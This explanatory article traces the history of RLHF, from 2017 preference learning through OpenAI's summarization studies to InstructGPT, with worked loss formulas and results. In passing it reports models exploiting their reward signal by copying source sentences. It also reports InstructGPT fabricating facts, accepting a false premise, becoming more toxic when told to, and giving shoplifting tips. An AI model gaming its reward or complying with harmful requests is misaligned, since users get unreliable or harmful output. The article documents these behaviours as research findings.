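The first explanation does not account so well for why labelers rejected the reference summaries. OpenAI reports that the researchers found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message, yet the labelers chose copied sentences over them nearly every time. The second explanation is that labelers wanted to work fast. They could see in a moment that a sentence came straight from the article, but checking a paraphrase took much longer. A labeler who always picks the summary that copies can get through many more tasks. The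 researchers failed to catch this because people were labeling while the model trained, which left little time to check the labels.

The researchers, however, inferred this shortcut from the labelers' choices without observing it, and labelers had good reason to reject some of the reference summaries. One Reddit user wrote several paragraphs about the singer Emma Blackery, whose songs could bring him close to tears and whose talent he envied, and summarized them as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The copying model skipped the post's opening line and reproduced the next few sentences almost word for word, which at least told the reader that he was a musician who loved her music.

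How much a model copied also depended on what it tended to write before it was trained on labels. That training raised the share of copied sentences in every case, because the labels rewarded copying. On Reddit, the share ended at 6% for a model that had first learned to imitate the reference summaries and 71% for one that had not.

### Reddit posts in 48 tokens

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained only on Reddit posts. They didn't train on the news dataset because copying from the article works too well there. They filtered the roughly three million posts in the TL;DR dataset down to 123,169, keeping posts from forums a general reader can understand where the poster's own summary was 24 to 48 tokens long. They set the length limits to stop models from being preferred simply for writing more.

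The researchers also defined the task more narrowly. A good summary had to fit within 48 tokens and convey the post faithfully to someone who could not read the original. Labelers now compared two summaries at a time, and the study's public dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

The new models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts, then trained it with PPO against a reward model for one million summaries. In 2019 they had tried this order only as a side experiment.

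"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) measured quality by how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the reference. A model that imitated the references perfectly should score about 50%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback scored 61%, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one scored about 70%. The largest supervised model, about ten times the size of the smaller feedback-trained model, scored 43%. For this task, training on comparisons improved quality more than a tenfold increase in size did.

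Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important points, and overall quality. The feedback-trained models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four, with the biggest improvement in coverage. The larger model received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries.

The reference summaries were a low standard for comparison because Reddit users wrote them for fun or as a courtesy to other readers. A professional editor would probably have scored well above 23%. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* acknowledges that the models had probably not reached human-level performance and could still write inaccurate summaries.

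### How much of the gain was length?

Even within the 48-token limit, a summary can gain by being longer, because it has room for more of the post. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the limit. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. In simplified form, it predicts

P(model's summary preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × log(model's length / reference's length)))).

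Here a stands for the difference in quality between the model's summaries and the references, and b for the labelers' preference for longer summaries. If the two summaries are equally long, the logarithm is zero and only a remains. The prediction for that case is the length-controlled preference.

Correcting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's preference rate from 70% to about 65%, so length explains roughly 5 of the 20 percentage points by which the model exceeded an even split. This is an estimate because it assumes that length affects every comparison in the same way. The correction may remove too much, since using the available space to cover more of the post is part of writing a good summary.

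### News articles without training on news summaries

The researchers then gave the Reddit-trained models articles from CNN/Daily Mail, which were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style. The models had seen news during pretraining, but none of the human comparisons involved news.

Labelers rated the results on the 7-point scale. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback on Reddit did much better than models trained only to imitate Reddit summaries. It came close to a model of the same size trained on the news references, although its summaries were only about half as long. It scored slightly below the human references in the raw ratings and above them after an adjustment for length. The model had evidently learned something from the comparisons about summaries in general, beyond the habits of Reddit users.

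Lead-3 still beat the news references, even with the new labelers. To find out why, the researchers this time examined 20 cases in which a labeler had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from a news page, written for readers who could also see the headline, and were never meant to stand alone. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

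This finding weakens the second explanation of the 2019 results, at least for news. Under the 2019 instructions, a summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the article, so a conscientious labeler would have rejected many of these highlights. Some labelers may still have taken the shortcut, but a preference for lead-3 over the news references is not good evidence of it.

### What the 2020 study cost

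Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days, compared with about one day for an Atari agent in 2017. Human labor grew even more, from about five hours for Christiano and colleagues' 5,000 comparisons of video clips to thousands of hours for the summarization data. This works out to roughly two minutes or more per summary comparison, because a labeler had to read a whole post and two summaries.

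The money spent on labelers might have been better spent paying people to write good summaries for a supervised model to imitate, in place of the uneven ones by Reddit users. Stiennon and colleagues did not test this because it would have cost too much. Their results show that feedback from paid, carefully instructed labelers beats imitation of free summaries from the internet, but they don't separate the effect of learning from comparisons from the effect of having better human data.

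The evaluation also favored the feedback-trained models, because they were trained on the preferences of the project's own labelers, and labelers from the same project judged the results. The supervised models were not trained on those preferences, so they might have lost even if they were good by some other standard.

Later work supports part of the result. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the system with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size, and found that quality rose with size. The two larger models did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The reproduction shows that the training procedure works outside OpenAI, but it is less informative about what people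 prefer because another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the comparisons with the references.

### Which changes repaired the failures of 2019?

The clearest improvement was less copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured how many of the word pairs in a summary appear in the same order in the post. By this measure, their feedback-trained models copied less than untuned pretrained models. In the 2019 study, the feedback-trained models had copied much more than the untuned ones, although that study counted whole sentences rather than word pairs.

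By 2020, labelers and researchers also agreed more closely on what made a good summary. In 2019, labelers chose the opening sentences of a Reddit post over its reference summary 97% of the time, but in 2020, simple copying strategies did poorly on Reddit posts. Accuracy probably improved as well, but the 2020 study has no count comparable to the earlier checks of 30 summaries.

Too many things changed at once to credit the improvement to any one of them. The researchers list larger models, labels collected in batches, closer agreement between researchers and labelers, and technical changes such as a separate network for the value function. They also filtered the posts, shortened the summaries and started from a supervised model.

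The supervised start is a strong candidate to explain the reduction in copying. When the 2019 study tested it with the original labelers and GPT-2, copying on Reddit fell to 6%. But labelers disliked that model's summaries, most of which were inaccurate, so something else must have made paraphrasing reliable enough for people to prefer it.

Model size may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The smaller 2020 model was less than twice the size of the GPT-2 model used in 2019, and people preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times larger than that 2020 model to the reference summaries less than half the time. Better pretraining may also have contributed.

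OpenAI emphasizes the role of the labelers. It hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour so that rushing earned them nothing extra, and stayed in regular contact with them. Copied sentences did poorly on Reddit posts, which fits this account but could also be due to the shorter length limit. Two or three copied sentences could fit into 75 tokens, but 48 tokens often leave room for only one or two, and few posts contain a sentence that sums up the whole story. Training the 2020 models on labels collected as in 2019 would have helped to separate these causes, but neither study did this.

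## What did InstructGPT do differently from the summarization work?

The 2020 models were trained only to write faithful summaries of Reddit posts, in at most 48 tokens. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same basic method to requests of almost any kind. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 language models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and called the trained versions InstructGPT.

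### From one task to any request

Most of the requests came from customers of OpenAI's API, the service through which outside developers use its models. These customers had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where they repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on their data.

Labelers sorted the prompts by type. Generating text, such as stories, made up 45.6% of them, open questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. Summarization made up only 4.2%. A typical customer might ask for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, or five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

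No single definition of a good response fits every prompt, so the labelers had to work out what each user wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. With customers' prompts they could only guess, because they didn't know what the answers were for. The researchers asked them to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. These goals can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

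OpenAI had already gone beyond short summaries in 2021. Jeff Wu and colleagues used RLHF to summarize whole books, and Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT to answer questions using a web browser. In April 2022, shortly after the InstructGPT paper, the AI company Anthropic described an assistant it had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless.

### Three stages and their prompts

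The project needed instructions to train on, but customers rarely sent any to the ordinary GPT-3, so labelers wrote the first prompts. They invented some tasks, wrote some instructions with several worked examples, and based other prompts on uses that people had named when applying for access to the API. OpenAI trained an early model on labelers' answers and, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), deployed it in January 2021. Most of the later data came from customers' prompts to that model. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and never used the same customer's prompts for both training and testing.

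| Stage | What people supplied | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Total for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A written answer | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| PPO | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

For the first stage, OpenAI paid people to write good answers, whereas the 2020 models had imitated Reddit users' own summaries. The data contained 12,725 training prompts but fewer distinct instructions, because the researchers built several prompts from one instruction by swapping in different worked examples. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the labelers' prompts and 88 for the customers'.

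In the second stage, labelers ranked several responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model had far more than 33,207 comparisons to learn from, even though there were only 33,207 prompts. Most of the responses came from supervised models, and a few from models already trained with PPO. Policies of all three sizes were trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model.

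The third stage needed no new labels. PPO trained the policy on about 256,000 responses to customers' prompts, roughly eight per prompt, whereas the summarization models had trained on a million responses.

### Mixing pretraining back into PPO

The first models trained this way got worse at several standard language benchmarks. The researchers call this kind of loss an "alignment tax", and they worried that developers would avoid a safer model if it was less capable. Their remedy was PPO-ptx, which alternates between PPO and ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text. In slightly simplified notation, it maximizes

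objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ].

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's response, r is the reward model's score and z is a passage of pretraining text. The policy gives the response the probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y|x). E means an average over prompts and responses in the first term and over passages in the second.

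The summarization work already used the first term. If β is 0.02 and a response scores 1.2 but is now about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model (a natural logarithm of 10), its reward is 1.2 − 0.02 × 10 = 1.0.

The second term is new and grows when the policy assigns a higher probability to the pretraining text. The researchers set its coefficient, γ, to 27.8; setting γ to zero gives plain PPO. They used eight pretraining passages for every response, which doubled the training time.

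The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored when the prompt contained no worked examples. The HellaSwag score is the percentage of correct answers. The other scores measure how closely the output matches a correct answer or translation. Higher is better for all of them, including HellaSwag.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
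| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

PPO-ptx did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It recovered about four-fifths of the points that plain PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and about two-thirds on translation, but only about one-seventh on DROP. The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored nearly as low on DROP, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of that loss.

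Adding worked examples to the prompt closed much of the remaining gap with GPT-3. With them, PPO-ptx scored 69.9 on SQuADv2 against GPT-3's 69.8, and 33.3 on DROP against 35.3. The lower scores without examples may therefore reflect answers in the wrong format more than a lost ability to answer.

The researchers also tried a simpler solution, strengthening the KL penalty. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. This did not fully restore the benchmark scores, and the policy earned much less reward. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect the model's behavior on other kinds of text, which the pretraining passages cover directly.

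Labelers liked the models about equally with and without the pretraining mix. Unless stated otherwise, "InstructGPT" refers to the PPO-ptx version.

### Which answers did people prefer?

For the main evaluation, labelers judged responses to prompts from customers whose data the models had never trained on. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 points.

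Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced more requests of the same kind, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. The researchers therefore also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples that made it more likely to follow instructions. Two of them competed to find the best prefix, each experimenting with GPT-3 for an hour, and the prefix with the highest reward-model score won. The largest InstructGPT still beat the prefixed GPT-3 71% of the time (±4 points), and the 1.3-billion-parameter version also beat it. A longer search might have found a better prefix, but these comparisons are fairer than the ones with plain GPT-3.

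The test prompts could also have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model. The results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's outputs to those of the largest GPT-3, but this does not mean that the smaller model had GPT-3's abilities. On HellaSwag without worked examples, it scored 55%, compared with 78% for the largest GPT-3.

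The researchers also tested whether any training on instructions would have helped as much. They trained the largest GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, FLAN and T0, with about a million examples from each. InstructGPT won 78% of comparisons with the FLAN model and 79% with the T0 model. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that public collections favor tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up 57%.

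In a small outside test on the 2020 task, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had people compare model summaries of 100 Reddit posts with the posters' own. The InstructGPT model on OpenAI's API won 35% of the time and GPT-3 won 19%. The specialized summarization model of 2020 had won about 70%, but with different judges and instructions, so the gap may not mean that InstructGPT's breadth made it worse at summarizing. OpenAI also trained the models on its API with a slightly different method from the one in the InstructGPT paper. It later disclosed that one of them, text-davinci-002, had learned by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7, without PPO. Results from the API are therefore weak evidence about the reinforcement learning stage.

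### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

The researchers measured how often the models made up facts on closed tasks, such as summarizing an article, where a response should use only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of its responses and GPT-3 in 41%.

They also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Two of the benchmark's creators pointed out that the automatic scoring exaggerated the improvement, and the researchers more modestly described the improvement in human ratings as "small but significant". InstructGPT could still accept a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it described theories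 that it had invented.

For toxicity, the models completed sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that includes rude and offensive openings. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the completions on a scale where higher means more toxic. The results depended on the instruction that came before the sentence:

| Instruction | GPT-3 (175 billion) | InstructGPT (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|
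| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic only when the instruction told it to be. Human ratings showed the same pattern for the first two conditions. The third row results from teaching a model to follow instructions while ranking helpfulness above harmlessness. In another example, InstructGPT gave practical tips to a user who wanted to steal from a grocery store.

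The tests for bias found no improvement. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how strongly a model favors one version. The measure is entropy, which is 1 bit if the model gives both versions equal probability and about 0.47 if it gives them 90% and 10%. On the gender pairs, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. With the respectful instruction, GPT-3 scored 0.796 and InstructGPT 0.696, so InstructGPT was more biased by this measure. But lower entropy shows only that a model is more certain of its choice, whether or not that choice follows a stereotype, and the researchers found no clear pattern.

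### What did reinforcement learning add to supervised fine-tuning?

Comparisons with GPT-3 combine the effects of all three stages. The results table in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* also includes the supervised model:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts on closed tasks (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
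| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the reduction in toxicity and most of the gain in appropriateness. It also prevented made-up facts better than the full procedure did. InstructGPT's rate of made-up facts is 17% in the table and 21% in the paper, both at least twice the supervised model's 8%.

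Two things could explain why the full procedure produced more made-up facts. The supervised model imitated short answers, which leave less room for made-up facts. The labelers' instructions during training also put helpfulness above truthfulness, so the reward model may have given higher scores to fuller answers that contained some errors. The researchers did not test either explanation.

Reinforcement learning improved results on TruthfulQA, where the supervised model did no better than GPT-3. It also had a large effect on overall preference, with InstructGPT winning 73% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model.

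The 2020 study left open whether money spent on comparisons would be better spent on good human-written examples. This result is relevant to that question because the supervised model still clearly lost when it had paid examples to imitate. However, the two kinds of data did not have equal budgets. The researchers collected answers to about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000, and nobody tested how a supervised model would do if all the labor went into writing answers.

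The 73% also doesn't compare the same model before and after PPO. The supervised model in these comparisons was trained on the written answers for 16 passes. PPO started from a different supervised model, trained on them for only two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The researchers found that the choice of starting model made little difference, so this probably doesn't change the overall conclusion.

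### Compute, and how the recipe stands today

Ouyang and colleagues report computing costs in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a quadrillion calculations per second for a full day. For the largest model, the costs were:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

The reinforcement learning stage took about twelve times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, but both took far less than pretraining. These figures exclude the labelers' work and the training of the reward model. The researchers concluded that, for the tasks customers brought to the API, improving existing models with human feedback was a better use of resources than training larger ones.

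The order of the stages is still standard in teaching, and the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues follows it. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers RLHF alongside reasoning models, and lists both rewards learned from preferences and objectives based on verifiers, which check whether an answer is correct. Human preference is therefore now one source of reward among several. However, textbooks and surveys are better evidence of how researchers explain the method than of how companies train their latest models.

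## Which parts of the 2017 method survived, and which were dropped?

InstructGPT and the 2017 Atari agents learned by the same basic procedure, but OpenAI replaced or removed most of the parts around it.

| Part | 2017: games and robots | 2019: style and summaries | 2020: summaries | 2022: InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of judgment | Better of two clips, "tie" or "can't tell" | Best of four responses | Better of two summaries, on a 9-point confidence scale | Ranking of four to nine responses, ties allowed |
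| Loss | Logistic, on the difference between clip totals | Softmax over four scores | Logistic, on the difference between two scores | Logistic, averaged over all pairs in a ranking |
| Reward-model input | Observation and action (robots), last four frames (Atari) | Prompt and response | Post and summary | Prompt and response |
| Ensemble | Three models, averaged | One model | One model, the best of several training runs | One model |
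| Query selection | Pairs on which the three models disagree | None reported | No fixed plan, pairs from many different models | None reported, mostly responses from supervised models |
| Normalization | Mean 0, fixed spread | Mean 0, variance 1 | Reference summaries average 0 | Labelers' own answers average 0 |
| Guard against memorizing | Adaptive weight penalty, plus dropout in Atari | One pass over the labels | One pass | One pass |
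| Policy algorithm | TRPO (robots), A2C (Atari) | PPO | PPO | PPO, usually mixed with pretraining |

Comparisons survived after Ziegler and colleagues tried numerical ratings instead. In an early version of their 2019 project, they asked labelers to rate each response from 1 to 10, which can give more information per label. But two good labelers often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted as labelers got used to the output of a changing policy. When many scores clustered around 7 and 8, a careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. These observations come from practical experience, not a controlled test, but they agree with what the 2017 team saw.

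The reinforcement learning algorithm was easier to replace. Christiano and colleagues had written that any algorithm suited to the task would work, and the next Atari study used a form of deep Q-learning instead.

### One loss in four forms

All four systems turn a difference between scores into a probability with the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

In 2017, the score of a clip was R, the sum of its predicted rewards. Leaving ties and random errors aside, the loss for one comparison was

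loss = −log σ(R_chosen − R_other).

In 2019, labelers chose one response out of four. If r_b is the score of the chosen response, the loss was

loss = −log [ exp(r_b) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2) + exp(r3) + exp(r4)) ].

The paper omits the minus sign from this formula, evidently by mistake, since minimizing it as printed would lower the scores of the responses people liked. With two options, the fraction is exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r1) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))), which is σ(r1 − r2).

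In 2020, labelers compared two summaries, so the loss had this two-option form from the start. With r_w for the preferred summary and r_l for the other,

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

In 2022, labelers ranked K responses, where K was between four and nine. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the loss was the average over them:

loss = −[ 1 / (K(K − 1)/2) ] × Σ log σ(r_w − r_l).

When K is 2, there is one pair, and the formula is the same as in 2020.

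Suppose the reward model gives responses A, B, C and D the scores 1.3, 0.5, 0 and −0.2, and a labeler ranks them A, C, B, D. The ranking yields six pairs:

| The labeler prefers | Score difference | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| A to B | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| A to D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| C to B | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| C to D | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
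| B to D | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The average loss is 0.46. More than a third of the total comes from the one pair the reward model ranks in the wrong order, so training mainly raises C's score relative to B's. Under the 2019 method, the labeler would have picked only A, and the reward model would have learned nothing about the order of the other three.

The 2019 and 2022 losses are therefore not interchangeable, although both follow from the same assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues describe their formula as a special case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule, which covers a choice among any number of options. Strictly applied, that rule would treat a ranking of four responses as a series of choices: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. InstructGPT's loss instead adds up a term for each of the six pairs, as if they were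 separate judgments, even though anyone who ranks A above C and C above B has also ranked A above B.

### Why one prompt's pairs stayed together

Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs of responses into one dataset. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so a single pass over the shuffled pairs can adjust the network eight times on the same text. These reward models already tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

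The researchers solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single example in the batch used for each update. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, and the loss for all 36 pairs is calculated from those nine scores. This takes much less computing than processing every pair separately, and it improved the model's predictions on held-out data. A batch contained 64 prompts and so up to 2,304 comparisons. Because the loss is averaged over each prompt's pairs, a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with six.

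### What disappeared, and why

Researchers dropped the ensemble and the disagreement-based queries first, before anyone at OpenAI applied the method to text. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used up to 6,800 comparisons per game and picked the clips at random. Choosing clips by the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had worked no better than random selection, as some of the 2017 tests had already suggested, and had slowed the reward model's updates.

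The language-model papers do not explain why they used a single reward model. One likely reason is the computation needed for scoring, as an ensemble of three would have to score every response three times, and InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. The computation needed for training can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained each reward model with three to ten random seeds and kept the one that best predicted held-out judgments. They did this because the order of the data and the random starting weights of the final layer affected the results. An ensemble is meant to average out this kind of variation, and they already had the models to build one.

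No new rule replaced the 2017 formula for picking individual pairs to label. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that labeling in batches would suit active learning, which looks for the most informative examples to label, but they left it for later. In the 2020 summarization study, researchers had no systematic plan and used their judgment to decide, as they went along, which models to sample from. Their final training set included 12,779 comparisons between a Reddit user's summary and one from an early supervised model, and 4,256 between two summaries from the same PPO-trained policy.

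Ties disappeared more gradually. Ibarz and colleagues still counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. In 2019, labelers had to pick one of four responses. InstructGPT's labeling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training and gave no reason. This discards information about which scores should be close together. Labelers in 2020 also rated their confidence, but the loss used only which summary they preferred, so "slightly better" and "much better" counted the same. The researchers tested leaving out the less confident labels and found them less useful than the others but still worth including.

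The later papers also don't mention the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, or explain its absence. Two InstructGPT labelers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, so the assumption may still have been useful. The plain logistic formula can account for disagreement over similar responses by giving them similar scores, but it handles mistakes on obvious cases badly. Training for one pass may limit the damage, because the network trains on each wrong label only once, but none of the papers tested this.

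Adaptive regularization survived until 2019, when stopping after a single pass through the labels replaced it as the way to limit overfitting. The 2017 Atari reward model looped continuously over a buffer of the latest 3,000 labels, so it needed protection against memorizing them. Ibarz and colleagues kept the adaptive penalty and added random noise to the input images. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues turned dropout off and trained for a single pass, explicitly to avoid overfitting. Even when they collected labels during training, they restarted the reward model from the pretrained language model each time they retrained it and went through the accumulated labels once. The 2020 and 2022 reward models also trained for one pass.

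Normalization survived in a weaker form. The 2017 and 2019 systems fixed both the average and the spread of the rewards, while the later systems fixed only the zero point. The spread matters when there is a KL penalty, because doubling all the scores halves the penalty's relative weight. In 2019, the reward model could be retrained up to 19 times during one run. Fixing the spread kept its scale consistent and gave a clear meaning to the fixed score of −1 for text without a sentence or line break in the right place. The later systems froze the reward model, so its scale couldn't change while the policy trained, and there was less need to fix it.

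### Did the core stay the same?

Later work kept the 2017 method's comparison loss and its use of a reward model to train a separate policy, but changed what the reward model scored. In 2017, the network had to learn a reward for each step of a clip from preferences between whole clips, while later reward models gave one score to a whole response. The policy's objective also changed, and from 2019 on it included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

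The part that survived was older than the 2017 system. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* traces its reward modeling to learning to rank, a field that trains search engines to order their results, sometimes from users' clicks. Later systems dropped most of what Christiano and colleagues had added to make the loss work with deep networks and a few thousand labels. Those additions may have helped in 2017, but the method did not depend on them.

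### Can one score represent people's preferences?

All four losses also kept the Bradley–Terry assumption that one set of scores can account for everyone's choices. Critics object that real preferences differ between people and can be intransitive, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

A group can have circular preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose three labelers rank three summaries. One puts accuracy first and ranks them A, B, C. Another cares most about coverage and ranks them B, C, A. The third prefers a natural style and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair, when the true figure is 67%.

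Labelers disagree about which quality matters most. In one example from the 2020 study, a woman who grew up without her mother is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which her post never mentioned. The other was accurate but missed the essence of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers had picked this as a hard case, and preferences between only two summaries can't form a circle, but the example shows how disagreement over qualities can lead to one.

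Differences between labelers cause problems even when preferences aren't circular. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer response A by a score difference of 2, and 40% prefer B by a difference of 10. Labelers in the larger group pick A 88% of the time and those in the smaller group almost never do, so A wins about 53% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. But if both groups' scores are on the same scale, B is better on average, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8. Pooled comparisons show how often each response wins, but they can hide how strongly the minority prefers the other one.

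Recent work, including LEMUR and the survey by Liu and colleagues (both 2026), takes such differences seriously. *SP3O* (2026) takes up the separate objection to summing a clip's rewards. That objection is weaker for a language model that gives a single answer, because the labeler sees the whole response and does not have to guess what happens next.

One reply to the critics is that the simple model predicts people's choices well enough. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on choices from four-fifths of their labelers, the models predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the labelers had much in common. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, almost the same as the 72.4% figure, which makes it look as if the models could hardly do better.

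But a model can predict a labeler's choice more often than two labelers agree. If every comparison split labelers 84% to 16%, two of them would agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), while a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. If labelers instead all agreed on 45% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest, two of them would again agree about 73% of the time, but no model could beat that figure. The published averages are consistent with both cases, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy, if any, a model loses by using a single score.

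Another reply is that some of the disagreement is noise rather than a real difference in preferences. In the 2020 study, on comparisons that several people had labeled, individual labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model was designed for this kind of noise.

Another defense is that, in practice, reinforcement learning needs a number to maximize. A network that reads two responses together and predicts the winner could represent a circle of preferences, in which every response loses to another. There would then be no best response to train toward, and the policy would have to learn a mixture of responses, as a good rock-paper-scissors player mixes moves.

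These replies leave open whose preferences the score should represent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. They also call their test with new labelers preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

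## What does starting from a pretrained policy change?

The agents of 2017 started from random weights, so the first clips people compared showed no skill. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors instructions that covered how to compare failures. If neither of two Ant robots was standing, labelers had to prefer the one whose center was higher. A Hopper that moved left was worse than one that did not move. Labelers judging the pendulum could expect many ties, because it had often fallen in both clips. The ranking rules gave the reward model something to learn before the agent could do anything well.

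The approach needs some failures to be less bad than others, and random text doesn't provide that. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible 24-token continuations, nearly all of them gibberish. A labeler picking the happiest of four random strings would have no reason to prefer one. Some Atari games have a milder version of this problem, and researchers addressed it there first.

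### Demonstrations before comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues had the agent imitate an expert before anyone compared its clips, to address two weaknesses in learning from comparisons alone. An agent that explores at random shows the labeler only a narrow range of behavior, and comparisons provide little information, a few hundred bits per hour of labeling.

The expert was a game tester who had recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The five episodes of *Montezuma's Revenge* add up to about 20 minutes of play. By comparison, the full set of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours at the 750 labels per hour the researchers assumed. Training went through four steps:

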